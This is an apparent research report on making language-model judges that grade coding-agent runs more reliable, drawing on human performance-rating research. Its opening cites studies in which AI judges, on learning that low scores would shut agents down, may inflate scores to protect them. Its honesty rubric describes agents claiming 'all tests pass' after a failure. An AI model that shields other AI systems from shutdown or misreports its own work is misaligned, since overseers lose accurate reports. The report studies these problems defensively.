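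Removing the author's name takes little effort and prevents the shifts that explicit labels cause, but it is less certain to work on real trajectories. Even without labels or model-written text, a simple statistical program correctly identified 51% of the time which of the ten models had made a selection, against 10% by chance. Chae and colleagues' judges apparently didn't use that signal, but an agent's code and messages contain far stronger ones. A trajectory may also include the model's name in its opening instructions or in the notes attached to code changes. Chae and colleagues leave open whether withholding authorship reliably removes the bias.

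Consequences for the agent are easier to withhold from the judge. In the tasks set at OpenBrain, a fictional company, the same document held the grading instructions and the shutdown rule. A team can leave the shutdown threshold out of the judge's instructions and have an ordinary program apply it to the finished score. The judge doesn't need to be told what the score will mean for the agent, but its instructions should explain how a fault would affect customers, because a wrong due date on one invoice is less serious than the same fault on thousands.

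Judges that can open files need more care. The models in the grading tasks found the shutdown rule in company documents and the shared history in a memory file. A judge with access to the billing company's files could find a plan to replace the weaker agents. Restricting it to the code, the tests and the task would prevent this and still leave it the evidence it needs to catch the 29 February fault.

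If a judge can't avoid learning about authorship, working relationships or stakes, a team could instruct it to ignore them. The follow-up to the peer-preservation study includes a version of the financial task that asks the judge to grade "objectively" and not to inflate scores. There is reason not to rely on such instructions, since Hu and colleagues' judges improved only slightly on the halo effect when told to keep to the stated criterion.

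A team can measure the bias in its own judge by scoring the same trajectories under three prompts. The first contains only the task and the rubric, the second adds that low-scoring agents face withdrawal, and the third instead adds a neutral paragraph of similar length, a control that Gupta and colleagues' experiment lacked. The sample should include plenty of doubtful cases like the billing repair, because flawless and hopeless runs leave little room for leniency.

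## Behaviourally anchored scales and rubrics for judges

Doubtful cases like the billing repair leave room for leniency partly because many scales are vague. A company can ask its judge to rate from 1 to 5 whether an agent "communicates honestly about failures" without deciding what separates a 2 from a 3. Each rater then has to supply a definition. *Rating Scales and Shared Meaning*, a note on questionnaires, warns that people use a scale's categories in their own ways when they lack clear, shared definitions.

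A behaviourally anchored rating scale defines each point with concrete examples of behaviour. The psychologists Patricia Smith and L. M. Kendall introduced the method in 1963, in *Retranslation of Expectations*, for rating hospital nurses. The equivalent for a language model judge is a rubric that describes what an agent does at each score.

### Smith and Kendall's procedure

Experts in the job first collect critical incidents, which are short descriptions of clearly good or clearly bad things a worker did. For coding agents, engineers could read trajectories and write down incidents such as "the agent reported that one test still failed and named it". The experts then group similar incidents and define what each group has in common. Each group becomes a dimension, or trait, with its own scale.

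A second group of experts receives the definitions and the incidents in shuffled order, and assigns each incident to a dimension. Smith and Kendall called this retranslation because it resembles checking a translation by translating it back. The scale's developers keep an incident only if enough of these experts, often 50% to 75%, assign it to its original dimension. Suppose an agent listed the results of all fourteen test runs in its closing message. Some engineers would assign this incident to honesty and others to efficiency, so the developers would discard it.

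The experts then rate how good or bad each surviving behaviour is, usually on a scale with five to nine points. Here, five engineers rate two invented incidents in which a test failed.

| Incident | Ratings | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent warns only that "edge cases may remain" | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3 | 0.7 |
| The agent doesn't mention the failed test but attaches the full test log | 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 | 3 | 2.0 |

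The vague warning and the attached log have the same average rating, but the engineers disagree about whether attaching a log counts as disclosure. A judge would have to answer the same question with no more guidance than the engineers had. If the engineers drop every incident whose ratings have a standard deviation above 1.5, they remove the attached log, and the vague warning becomes the anchor for a 3.

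### What the scales achieved with people

The procedure takes a lot of work, and comparisons with simpler scales were disappointing. Schwab, Heneman and DeCotiis reviewed the research in 1975 and concluded that the method's strength might lie more in the dimensions it produces than in using behaviours instead of numbers as anchors. In 1980 Landy and Farr called for a halt to research on rating formats, because changing the format had made little difference. Kingstrom and Bass reviewed the comparative studies in 1981 and also found little difference between anchored scales and other formats.

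It is plausible that anchored scales help mainly because building them forces people to define the dimensions of performance. The builders have to argue about which behaviours matter and which belong together, and a plain numerical scale for the same dimensions keeps most of that benefit. Sprecher (1965), in *Clarifying Anchored Rating Scales Based on Performance Incidents*, developed scales of Smith and Kendall's type and used factor analysis to divide ratings of engineers into separate components, which any rating format could use.

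Lenient ratings can come partly from the wording of a scale's labels. *Effects of verbally labeled anchor points on the distributional parameters* describes a test of ordinary verbal labels, which were more negative than people had believed. Raters avoided the harsh-sounding labels and moved towards the high end of the scale.

The human evidence has two weaknesses as a guide to judges. Much of it comes from studies that compared formats by leniency, halo and reliability, but Murphy and Balzer later found that measures of leniency and halo hardly correlate with accuracy. Managers may also have inflated ratings for reasons that no description of behaviour could remove. In addition, managers who help to build a scale remember the discussion when they use it, whereas a judge has only the text. The wording of the anchors could therefore matter more for judges than it did for managers, though this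 is a conjecture.

### An anchored scale for honesty about failures

The table turns "communicates honestly about failures" into an anchored scale for a coding agent. A failure here means a failed test, an unfinished step or an unresolved error in the trajectory. If an agent's message fits several descriptions, the lowest one applies.

| Score | What the agent does in its closing message | Ambiguity removed |
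|---|---|---|
| 5 | Names every failure and explains its effect, for example that invoices issued on 29 February still get the wrong due date | Faulty code doesn't lower the honesty score if the agent reports the fault |
| 4 | Names every failure but doesn't explain the effects | A complete list is good, but a 5 requires a report the user can act on |
| 3 | Gives only a general warning, such as "edge cases may remain" | A vague caveat counts as partial disclosure |
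| 2 | Leaves out a failure, but claims nothing that contradicts it | Silence counts against the agent, but less than a false claim |
| 1 | Claims success where the record shows failure, for example by writing "all tests pass" after one has failed | The judge doesn't have to prove an intention to deceive |

If the billing agent's record contains a failed test for 29 February but its closing message describes a complete repair, the agent gets a 1 for honesty, even though the engineers gave the same message a 5 for communication. Much of the improvement comes from separating the two traits, as Schwab and colleagues would have expected.

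If nobody ran a test for that date, the record contains no failure to admit, so the judge should answer "not applicable". A judge that had to choose a number would probably give a 5. Agents with clean code would then get high honesty scores because they had no failures to admit, and the correlation between honesty and correctness scores would look like a halo effect.

A team could run the reassignment step with, say, six engineers and four models from different developers. Each would sort the shuffled incidents independently, with each model working in a new conversation. The team should count the engineers' and models' votes separately, because models often make the same mistakes and four matching votes from them may provide little more evidence than one.

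The intended judge should be one of the four models. If the engineers sort an incident correctly and the judge doesn't, the wording needs to change for that judge. If the models agree on an incident and the engineers disagree, the anchor may depend on a reading that is obvious only to models. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, cites research showing that rubrics a model writes for itself tend to be consistent within that model but differ considerably between models, which supports using several models.

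### Surgeons' remarks scored by GPT-4o

In *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback*, Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, an older model, with five-point anchored scales to rate 4,210 remarks that surgeons made to trainees during operations. Any conclusion about agents is therefore an extrapolation.

GPT-4o also wrote the scales. In each of five separate sessions, it read 50 remarks and proposed criteria, with anchors for scores of 1, 3 and 5. The researchers had GPT-4o score all the remarks on the resulting 27 criteria, then grouped the criteria whose scores rose and fell together. One group contained 16 criteria, including "specificity", "relevance" and four of the five called "clarity", so keeping them all would have meant measuring much the same thing 16 times. Grouping reduced the list to six: encouragement, urgency, actionability,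 timeliness, clarity and reflection.

Two people with surgical knowledge then scored 30 practice remarks. When they agreed on a score but GPT-4o gave a different one, Kocielnik and colleagues added the remark to the scale as an example, with at most two new examples per anchor. The two people and GPT-4o then scored 30 new remarks.

In the detailed results, the weighted kappa between GPT-4o and the people is 0.68 to 0.79 for five criteria and 0.54 for timeliness, where 1 is perfect agreement. (The paper's text gives 0.60 to 0.70 for the five.) The two people agreed with each other about as well, at 0.67 to 0.79 for the five and 0.44 for timeliness. These figures are imprecise because they are based on only 30 remarks. The range for encouragement, for instance, is 0.42 to 0.86.

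The judge therefore came close to human agreement, but we can't tell whether the anchors or the added examples helped, because nobody scored the remarks without them. Other models gave different scores on the same finished scales. Agreement with GPT-4o averaged 0.53 for Mistral Small 3.2 and 0.60 for Qwen3-Next, and Mistral's agreement on encouragement was only 0.25. Kocielnik and colleagues advise checking the scores against human scores again whenever the judge model changes.

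### Anchors, overall scores and checklists compared

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared short and detailed rubrics on ten recent judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The judges rated sentences for toxicity and sentiment. The shortest prompt gave only the task and the scale. The longest also described the points of the scale and added scoring principles, a reasoning procedure and several examples.

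The detailed prompt reduced the average size of a judge's bias on toxicity from 0.21 to 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. It made almost no difference for sentiment, where the judges already agreed closely with people. People also agreed less about toxicity, which fits the idea that descriptions help most where the standard is vague. Judges using a scale from −3 to 3 rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, probably because they took the midpoint, 0, to mean "neutral". Longer prompts reduced this error.

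The same judges also marked 600 answers to very hard exam questions as right or wrong, with the correct answer in front of them. Detailed instructions barely changed their accuracy, but the share of their errors that involved marking a wrong answer as right fell by 28.9 percentage points. For example, a judge that used to make 20 errors, 12 of them too lenient, would still make about 20, but only about 6 would be too lenient. Vaugrante and Hagendorff took most of the "true" verdicts from agreement among the judges, so the test would miss any error that nearly all of them shared. The test also can't separate the effect of the descriptions from that of the examples and the reasoning procedure.

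Huynh, Shelby and colleagues compared overall scores with yes-or-no checklists in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026). Two older judges assessed how well chatbots had followed instructions. The table gives the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between each judge's ratings and those of experts who used the same type of rubric.

| Rubric | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
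|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| One overall score, with three scored examples | 0.585 | 0.578 |
| Checklist, one question per request | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Checklist, one question per request, with examples | 0.471 | 0.426 |
| Checklist, all questions in one request | 0.167 | 0.166 |

The checklists did worse, especially when the judge answered every question at once, because it was then strongly biased towards "yes". But the comparison isn't entirely fair to checklists, because the experts' checklist results differ from their overall scores and may have been harder to match.

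Examples did not help every judge. On student essays, adding examples and context raised GPT-4o's agreement with people about word choice from 0.452 to 0.554 but lowered Llama's from 0.547 to 0.507. Huynh and colleagues conclude that teams need to test a rubric on their own task and judge.

None of these comparisons used agent runs. The closest evidence on work by AI systems comes from *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026), which studied AI responses to ordinary workplace tasks. People with experience in each occupation had rated the responses on a nine-point scale by how much editing they needed. On this scale, 1 meant complete rework, 7 meant just good enough to use without edits, and 9 meant superior quality.

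Lyu and Thompson tested 33 judge set-ups, which combined various models, prompts and training methods. On average, 29 gave lower scores than the human workers and four gave higher scores. The workers accepted 61.1% of the responses, meaning they rated them 7 or higher. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted 3.0%, and Llama 3.3 70B accepted 97.9%. Each response had only one human rating, so the workers may have been wrong about many of them, but the two models' acceptance rates are too far apart for both to have applied the same standard.

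The concrete anchors thus did not make the judges equally severe. This may be because "needs no edits" describes a consequence instead of an observable behaviour, so each judge still has to decide what deserves editing. Most of the judges were severe here, which weakens the earlier pattern of judges being mostly lenient towards model-written text.

### When rewording a rubric changes the verdict

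A rubric can define the standard clearly and still affect a judge in unintended ways. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested this with five judges, which read agent runs alongside a written safety policy and labelled each run safe or unsafe. The researchers reworded the policy without changing its meaning, by changing the sentence structure, replacing words with synonyms, or moving the exceptions to the front. Three people checked a sample of 500 rewordings for equivalence.

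Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same, so Weng and colleagues first measured this variation and subtracted it. They also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change verdicts.

| Judge | Changed with identical prompt | Extra changes, equivalent wording | Extra changes, exceptions moved | Changed from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
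| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

In Weng and colleagues' data, a real change of standard had a far larger effect on every judge than meaningless rewording did, and nearly all the verdicts it changed moved in the expected direction. These figures don't support their conclusion that judges respond about as strongly to both. The judges do respond to the policy's content, but a team that moves the policy's exceptions to a new section could still change several verdicts in a hundred by accident.

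GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge, changed its judgements no more often when prompts had equivalent wording than when they were identical. Weng and colleagues still rate it "fragile" because 31% of its changes were on clear-cut runs with equivalent wording, but those changes could be due to the judge's ordinary randomness.

How much a rubric's wording affects a judge also depends on the policy. Of the four cheaper judges, GPT-5.4 mini was the least affected under one policy and the most affected under another. A company should therefore test its own rubric, for instance by scoring the same 100 trajectories with two equivalent versions and then repeating one of them.

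### Criteria that interfere with one another

Chen and colleagues describe research in which listing criteria encouraged judges to ignore whatever the list left out, and each added criterion created new ways for the criteria to influence one another. Rubrics improved accuracy on ordinary cases but reduced it on cases designed to mislead the judge.

Some criteria also depend on others. "Explains the effect of each failure" makes sense only if there was a failure, and a formula that adds up the points can reward an agent for a criterion that never applied. The "not applicable" answer in the honesty scale prevents this, provided the program that combines the scores leaves the item out instead of counting it as zero or full marks.

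A bad rubric can make a judge less accurate than it would be with no rubric. In one test that Chen and colleagues cite, carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9%. In another, replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones improved accuracy by an average of 27%. The model-written rubrics focused on features such as format and length but neglected unstated requirements such as safety. Collecting incidents from real runs, as Smith and Kendall's procedure requires, should make such omissions less likely.

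Some work may also be hard to divide into criteria. On a set of legal tasks, rubric scores had a rank correlation of only 0.150 with the quality order, while choosing the better of two answers reached 0.908. A team that only needs to choose between two agents may do better with direct comparisons, though these can't show whether either agent is good enough to release.

### Biases that anchors can and cannot reduce

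Anchors are most likely to help when a judge has seen the relevant evidence but lacks a standard for scoring it. They may make judges less lenient and keep scores from clustering at one point, though the effect can vary across the scale. When GPT-5 was given example drawings for every score in the clock-drawing test, it recognised many more of the best drawings but few more of the worst. Anchors may also limit halo effects by tying a score to one behaviour, though explicit instructions hardly helped the judges in Hu and colleagues' study to keep criteria separate.

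A judge can also identify the fault and the rule that applies but still give too high a score, as the auditor in *The Last Human-Written Paper* did. One solution is to have a program assign the score. For the honesty scale, the judge would quote each failure in the record, any sentence in the closing message that mentions it, and any claim that contradicts it. The program would assign a 1 if there was a contradicting claim and a 2 if a failure had no matching sentence. The judge would still have to decide whether a warning was general or specific, but it could no longer give a high score despite a false claim it had already identified.

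If the judge overlooks the failed test for 29 February, it will answer "not applicable", however clear the anchors are. Requiring a quotation for every failure may make the judge search more carefully, but can't help if the test result isn't in the record.

Anchored scales also don't remove errors that the judge shares with the agent. A judge that misses the same problems will accept the agent's claim that the repair is complete and have no reason to give a 1. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference can also persist when the criteria are explicit.

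## Rater training and its counterparts for judges

Even with a good scale, two raters can apply the same description differently, so organisations also train their raters. Some training covers common rating errors, and some shows raters what good, average and poor work looks like. Developers do something similar when they write "be objective" or include scored examples in a judge's prompt.

### Warning people about errors

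Rater-error training began as a short talk, which Bittner described in 1948. A trainer defined halo and leniency and told raters to avoid them. By 1975 Latham, Wexley and Pursell had turned the talk into a workshop, where raters scored a filmed performance and learned how prone they were to each error.

*The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamoulis, 1990) reports that many studies had found less halo and leniency after rater training. Only three studies published before 1981 had checked accuracy, and none found an improvement. In the last of the three, by Bernardin and Pence (1980), training reduced both leniency and halo, but the trained raters were less accurate than untrained raters.

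Bernardin and Pence argued that the raters had learned a response set, a habit of producing a certain pattern of scores whatever they see. A rater who has learned to treat high averages and correlated traits as mistakes would change even the error-free scores that Judge A gave the four coding agents. The rater would lower some scores and move others further apart, and every change would make the scores less accurate.

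### Teaching people a shared standard

In 1981 Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training as an alternative. Raters first read a job description and discuss what the job requires. They then score three short accounts of someone doing the job and justify each score. Workers and supervisors have already rated these accounts as outstanding, average and unsatisfactory. The trainer gives the correct scores and explains them, and the group discusses any differences. For example, an engineer might give the billing repair a 4 for correctness because 29 February comes only once every four years. The trainer would explain why the company's standard makes it a 3.

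By 1990 Stamoulis had found six published tests of frame-of-reference training, all of which reported an improvement in some measure of accuracy. Some of the comparisons were unfair, because in three studies only the frame-of-reference group practised and got feedback, and in two it also trained for longer. Bernardin and Pence had tried an early version without practice, which did better than error training but no better than no training. Stamoulis gave the groups similar training formats and still found that frame-of-reference training improved accuracy.

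Two meta-analyses found that frame-of-reference training improves rating accuracy. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) compared four kinds of training, and *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) covered more than four times as many studies. However, *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity* (Maniar), a randomised trial with 47 surgeons, found no significant benefit from this training for ratings of suturing and knot-tying.

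One of the six early tests, by Hedge and Kavanaugh in 1988, trained university supervisors instead of students. The supervisors' ratings became slightly more accurate but also showed more halo. A team that measured only halo would have concluded that the training failed.

Training seems to have less effect on severity. Stamoulis found improvements in three of Cronbach's four parts of accuracy, but not in elevation, which concerns the average level of the scores. In *Using FACETS To Model Rater Training Effects*, Weigle (1994) studied eight experienced and eight inexperienced essay markers before and after training. Weigle concluded, as quoted in *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics*, that training "cannot make raters into duplicates of each other" but can make each one more consistent. Eckes cites several studies in which differences in severity remained after training, and one in which they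 lasted for three years.

### What corresponds to training in a judge

| Training for people | Counterpart for a judge | Evidence on judges |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about leniency and halo | An instruction such as "ignore length" | Direct tests |
| Sample cases with expert scores | Scored examples in the prompt | Direct tests |
| Reasons for the expert scores | Reasons attached to the examples | Mostly analogy |
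| Practice with feedback | Fine-tuning on human scores | Direct tests, but few |

The direct tests below used answers to questions, short essays and dialogues. Applying any of them to full trajectories is an extrapolation.

### Warnings in the prompt

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) warned three judges about seven biases, one at a time. To test authority bias, they had a judge choose between a right and a wrong answer to a factual question, with invented citations and scholarly jargon added only to the wrong one. In one arrangement, the warning named the bias before the judge read the answers. In another, the judge gave a verdict first and then reviewed it for that bias. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

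| Bias and judge | No warning | Warning | Review of own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority: Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 |
| Authority: gpt-oss-120b | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| Authority: Gemma 4 26B | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 |
| Length: Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0 | 95.2 | 98.6 |
| Length: gpt-oss-120b | 95.0 | 94.4 | 95.8 |
| Length: Gemma 4 26B | 76.4 | 75.4 | 91.6 |

Warnings helped greatly against false authority but hardly at all against length. Of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, warnings improved the result in 13 and made it slightly worse in seven, while reviews improved it in 20.

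A specific instruction also worked better than a vague one. When Opus 4.6 reviewed its verdicts for "any systematic bias", its accuracy on the authority test rose by 2 points, compared with 5.6 when the instruction named the bias. This suggests that telling a judge to "be objective" would do little, though nobody tested that wording here.

In the authority test, the answer with citations was always the wrong one, so a judge that learned to distrust citations would score higher, just as Bernardin and Pence's raters reduced leniency by marking everyone down. These accuracy figures don't measure how often such a judge would reject a right answer because it cites its sources.

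Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested for this kind of damage. They gave GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash five prompts, ranging from no warning about citations to a strict instruction to call a tie unless the substance differed. In one set of answer pairs, the answer without citations was slightly more specific than the one with them. GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 50.5% of the time without a warning and never under the strongest warnings.

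In another set, both answers reached the same correct conclusion, but the one with citations left out a step in the evidence. Two people independently preferred the answer without citations in 91 of these 100 pairs. As the warnings grew stronger, the judges began to call such pairs ties, and some did so before the prompt reached its strictest form. They no longer rewarded citations, but they also failed to detect a real difference in quality. Their accuracy stayed at 93% or higher when one answer was clearly wrong, so a team that tested its warning only on such cases would miss this problem.

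This is the closest parallel to Bernardin and Pence's result, although here the warned judges lost the ability to tell good work from better work and did not start giving wrong scores. Zhao and colleagues restored most of that ability by changing the material the judges compared. First, a model rewrote each answer without its display of sources but kept the reasoning and any gaps in it. In a separate request, the judge compared the rewritten answers and chose the better one in 96.5% to 100% of cases. For the billing repair, a team worried about the tidy closing message could show it to the judge only when scoring communication, not correctness.

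Changing the judging procedure can help even without warning the judge about bias. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had five older models compare chatbot answers using a rubric and step-by-step reasoning. Each model compared the answers twice, in opposite orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. Agreement with people rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but there was no clear gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o.

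### Scored examples in the prompt

People may learn a good deal from examples alone. Davis (2014) found that raters of spoken language tests already showed severity and consistency typical of working examiners before they had trained or seen the rubric. Davis suggests that the example responses in the first session may have been enough.

A judge can also learn the wrong thing from examples. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) used Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, to accept or reject answers to questions about videos. The prompt contained four examples with verdicts, and the researchers varied how many were acceptances. The judge marked the same 200 answers each time, 56.5% of which people had accepted.

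| Accepted examples | Answers the judge accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 63 |
| 2 of 4, first set | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 82 |
| 2 of 4, second set | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 69 |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 73 |

With three accepted examples, the judge became extremely lenient, making 66 wrong passes and seven wrong failures. It made more errors in total with one of the balanced sets, but these were split between 40 wrong passes and 42 wrong failures. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference, which matters for pass-or-fail decisions about agents.

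Examples skewed towards rejection had no matching effect. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model already leaned towards "yes", so the extra rejections only cancelled that lean. They used only one set of examples for each kind of skew, and the lenient set also contained a different mix of question types. A second collection of videos gave the same pattern with a smaller jump, of about 20 points above the human rate.

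Even when only one example is used, the choice of example can matter. Measured accuracy on the first collection ranged from 53% to 71% across five single examples. That range overstates the effect on the judge, because the model that wrote the answers also saw the examples. Ahmad and colleagues did not vary the order of examples, but they cite research from 2022 in which order alone changed accuracy by up to 30 points on other tasks.

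A team choosing examples for the billing agent should therefore include good, middling and bad repairs in similar numbers. It would also make sense to include a faulty repair with an excellent message and a sound repair with a clumsy one, so that the judge doesn't learn to associate good messages with good repairs. This second suggestion is inferred from how the judge learned the balance of verdicts, and it needs testing.

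### Judges fine-tuned on human ratings

Fine-tuning goes further than examples because it changes the model itself. Developers continue training an existing model on cases that humans have scored. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three openly available models to rate medical advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The models scored 405 answers from 0 to 2 for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. The training data consisted of 5,683 human scores for answers to other questions.

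Some versions also went through preference training on 2,935 pairs of answers where people had picked the better one. The table shows the correlation between each judge's scores and the human scores, using the best version where the researchers made several.

| Model | Untrained | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, then preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M 24B | .106 | .184 | .127 | .136 |
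| Gemma 3 27B | .124 | .166 | .164 | .155 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | .011 | .019 | .098 | .107 |

For two of the three models, using at most three scored examples per language and criterion worked as well as or better than training on thousands of scores. Picking the best fine-tuned version after seeing the results also overstates how well fine-tuning works, since two of the three fine-tuned versions of Gemma did worse than the model without fine-tuning.

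Mukherjee and colleagues combined the methods by giving a trained version of Sarvam-M three scored examples in each prompt. The model's agreement with people improved on all four criteria, including completeness, where examples without training had made no difference. But the overall correlation was only .184, so the judge's scores accounted for about 3% of the variation in the human scores.

Fine-tuning did stop the judges' scores from clustering. Before training, their scores varied about a third as much as people's (a ratio of 0.32), and after both kinds of training they varied slightly more than people's (1.08). Spreading scores out is much easier than making them accurate. A judge that gives four agents 2.8, 2.9, 3.1 and 3.2 can learn to give them 1, 2, 4 and 5 without changing their ranking.

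To see which had happened, Mukherjee and colleagues split the change in each judge's scores into three parts: a stretching of its old scores, a movement towards the human scores, and everything else. Movement towards the human scores never exceeded 3.5% of the total change. On completeness, agreement with people fell from .134 to .079. The training would have looked successful to a team that checked only for central tendency.

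The human scores may partly explain this result. The dataset merges ratings from 15 annotators without recording who gave which, so nobody can calculate how well the annotators agreed. If they disagreed a lot, no judge could have matched them closely. The result also comes from three mid-sized models on one kind of subjective question, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning fails in general.

Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Decider, a version of Qwen3.8-27B that Perplexity fine-tuned to choose among fixed answers, and got a more encouraging result. On learners' essays, Decider gave exactly the human score 47.1% of the time, compared with 14.1% to 29.8% for the three general-purpose judges. The human raters matched one another 51.4% of the time. Across all 27 comparisons with the general-purpose judges, Decider was clearly more accurate in eight and clearly less accurate in five.

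Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the general-purpose judges may score too low because human raters follow conventions that no rubric states. Frame-of-reference training is meant to teach raters such conventions, and fine-tuning could do the same for a judge. But the researchers didn't test the Qwen model without Perplexity's training, so they can't say how much the training contributed. Decider also still made many of the mistakes that language models share. On the errors it was most confident about, the other judges gave the same wrong answer 86.5% of the time, compared with the 47.9% expected if errors were independent.

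Developers can also fine-tune a model to look for errors, which resembles rater-error training. Yin and colleagues tested RBD-8B, a small critic that other researchers had trained to detect four biases in judges' verdicts. Its feedback made all three judges more accurate on the length test but less consistent when the order of the answers changed, although RBD-8B had been trained to detect order bias. Gemma's consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%. On three biases that RBD-8B had not seen in training, its feedback lowered accuracy in five of nine tests.

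Most of this research gives the judge scores without reasons, which leaves out a central part of frame-of-reference training. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) comes closer by inferring the reasoning behind human ratings and using it to fine-tune judges and refine the written instructions. It reported more reliable ratings, though the inferred reasons may differ from the ones the raters actually had. Engineers could write a sentence explaining each score given to an agent, but the reason to expect this to work better than scores alone comes mainly from research on human raters.

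### How a judge differs from a trainee

A trained manager remembers the standard at later appraisals, but examples in a prompt affect only the request that contains them. A team must therefore send them with every request, which takes few tokens for short answers but many for trajectories. Resending the examples keeps the standard from fading between cases, and the team can change it for every later rating by editing one file.

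*Rater training*, an experiment from 2017, found that making repeated practice ratings improves people's accuracy. Scoring thousands of practice runs doesn't change a model judge unless developers use the results to revise its prompt or train it further. But practice runs can still be used to test a warning about a suspicious feature. A team could have the judge score 2,000 runs with and without the warning, including some where the feature accompanies good work, to find out whether the warning improves accuracy or only changes the pattern of scores. Studies of human training rarely have enough ratings to check this in such detail.

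A judge fine-tuned on human scores can learn the biases in those scores. If the engineers gave extra credit for correctness when the message was tidy, a judge that learned to reproduce their scores would do the same, and it would look accurate when compared with them. None of the fine-tuning experiments above measured this, but it follows from how the training works. Frame-of-reference training reduces the risk by having the experts settle the correct scores before anyone learns from them, and a team can do the same with its training cases. Errors that all the experts share may still remain.

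Training materials that worked for managers may not work for models. Sachdeva and Boudol warn that a scale validated with human raters may not be valid when language models use it. Fine-tuning a judge also doesn't carry over to the provider's next release. A team can paste its old examples into a prompt for the new model, but they may not have the same effect, as Huynh and colleagues found with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

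## Calibration sessions, panels of judges and statistical correction

Training is meant to improve raters before they score anything. Many companies also correct ratings afterwards in a calibration session, a meeting where managers compare and revise their ratings before finalizing them.

### A calibration session step by step

*How calibration committees can mitigate performance evaluation bias* (Grabner, Künneke and Moers, 2020) describes calibration sessions at a large professional services firm. During the year, project leaders rate each employee's work on their projects. The employee's supervisor collects those ratings, meets the employee and usually proposes an overall rating from 1 to 5. Then all the supervisors and partners in an office meet.

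Each supervisor presents their employees and justifies the proposed ratings. Others who worked with an employee add their observations, and the committee looks at overtime, hours billed to clients and project ratings. It then agrees on a final rating, which affects the employee's pay. Afterwards the supervisors leave the room, and the remaining members rate the supervisors, partly on how well they rated their employees.

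Strategic Finance's *employee appraisals and the calibration process* describes a multinational where calibration committee members are usually one level above the supervisors and begin by agreeing on what each rating means. University of Colorado Boulder's *Performance Calibration* recommends a neutral facilitator from the personnel department and a written reason for every change.

### Less leniency, more crowding

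Demeré, Sedatole and Woods (2019) studied a multinational's performance ratings in *The Role of Calibration Committees in Subjective Performance Evaluation Systems*. The committees changed about a quarter of the ratings, and according to *Strategic Finance*, about 80% of the changes were downward. Supervisors' ratings became more consistent with one another and less lenient. But central tendency got worse, because the committees mostly lowered high ratings towards the middle of the scale.

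The committee at the professional services firm also tended to lower ratings rather than raise them. Grabner and colleagues examined 1,796 yearly records for 952 supervisors. The committee lowered at least one of the supervisor's proposed ratings and raised none in 23% of the records, and did the opposite in 4%. The firm also gave supervisors a reason to do their ratings well. Those whose proposals the committee cut unusually heavily got lower ratings themselves, and those who spread their ratings more widely were more likely to be promoted.

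None of this shows that the final ratings were more accurate, since nobody knew the correct ratings. Field research in other organisations found that ratings correlated more closely with other measures of job performance after calibration. However, managers had discussed some of those measures in the meetings, which alone could have raised the correlation.

Calibration sessions can also favour supervisors who are better placed to defend their ratings. Bol, De Aguiar and Lill (2025), in *Calibration in the Performance Evaluation Process*, studied 737 employees and 114 supervisors at a company in Brazil. Supervisors strategically withheld information. Those who could more easily avoid scrutiny and resist changes had fewer of their ratings changed, and their employees ended up with higher ratings, even after the researchers controlled for performance.

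In an online experiment, *Calibration Committees and Rating Distribution Guidance Effects on Leniency Bias* found some evidence that supervisors give more lenient initial ratings when they know a committee of their peers will review those ratings.

### Pooling, discussion and a shared standard

In a calibration session, several people pool their views of an employee, argue about them, and hold everyone to one standard. All of this happens in the same meeting, so the field studies can't show which part helped.

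A team using language model judges can apply three methods separately. It can average the scores of judges that never see one another's work, let judges read and answer one another's reasons, or compare a judge's scores with trusted scores for a fixed set of cases (an anchor set) and correct the difference by formula.

### What averaging removes

Suppose each judge's score for an agent's run contains a random error with a variance of 1, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error of k judges is:

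variance = 1/k + (1 − 1/k) × ρ

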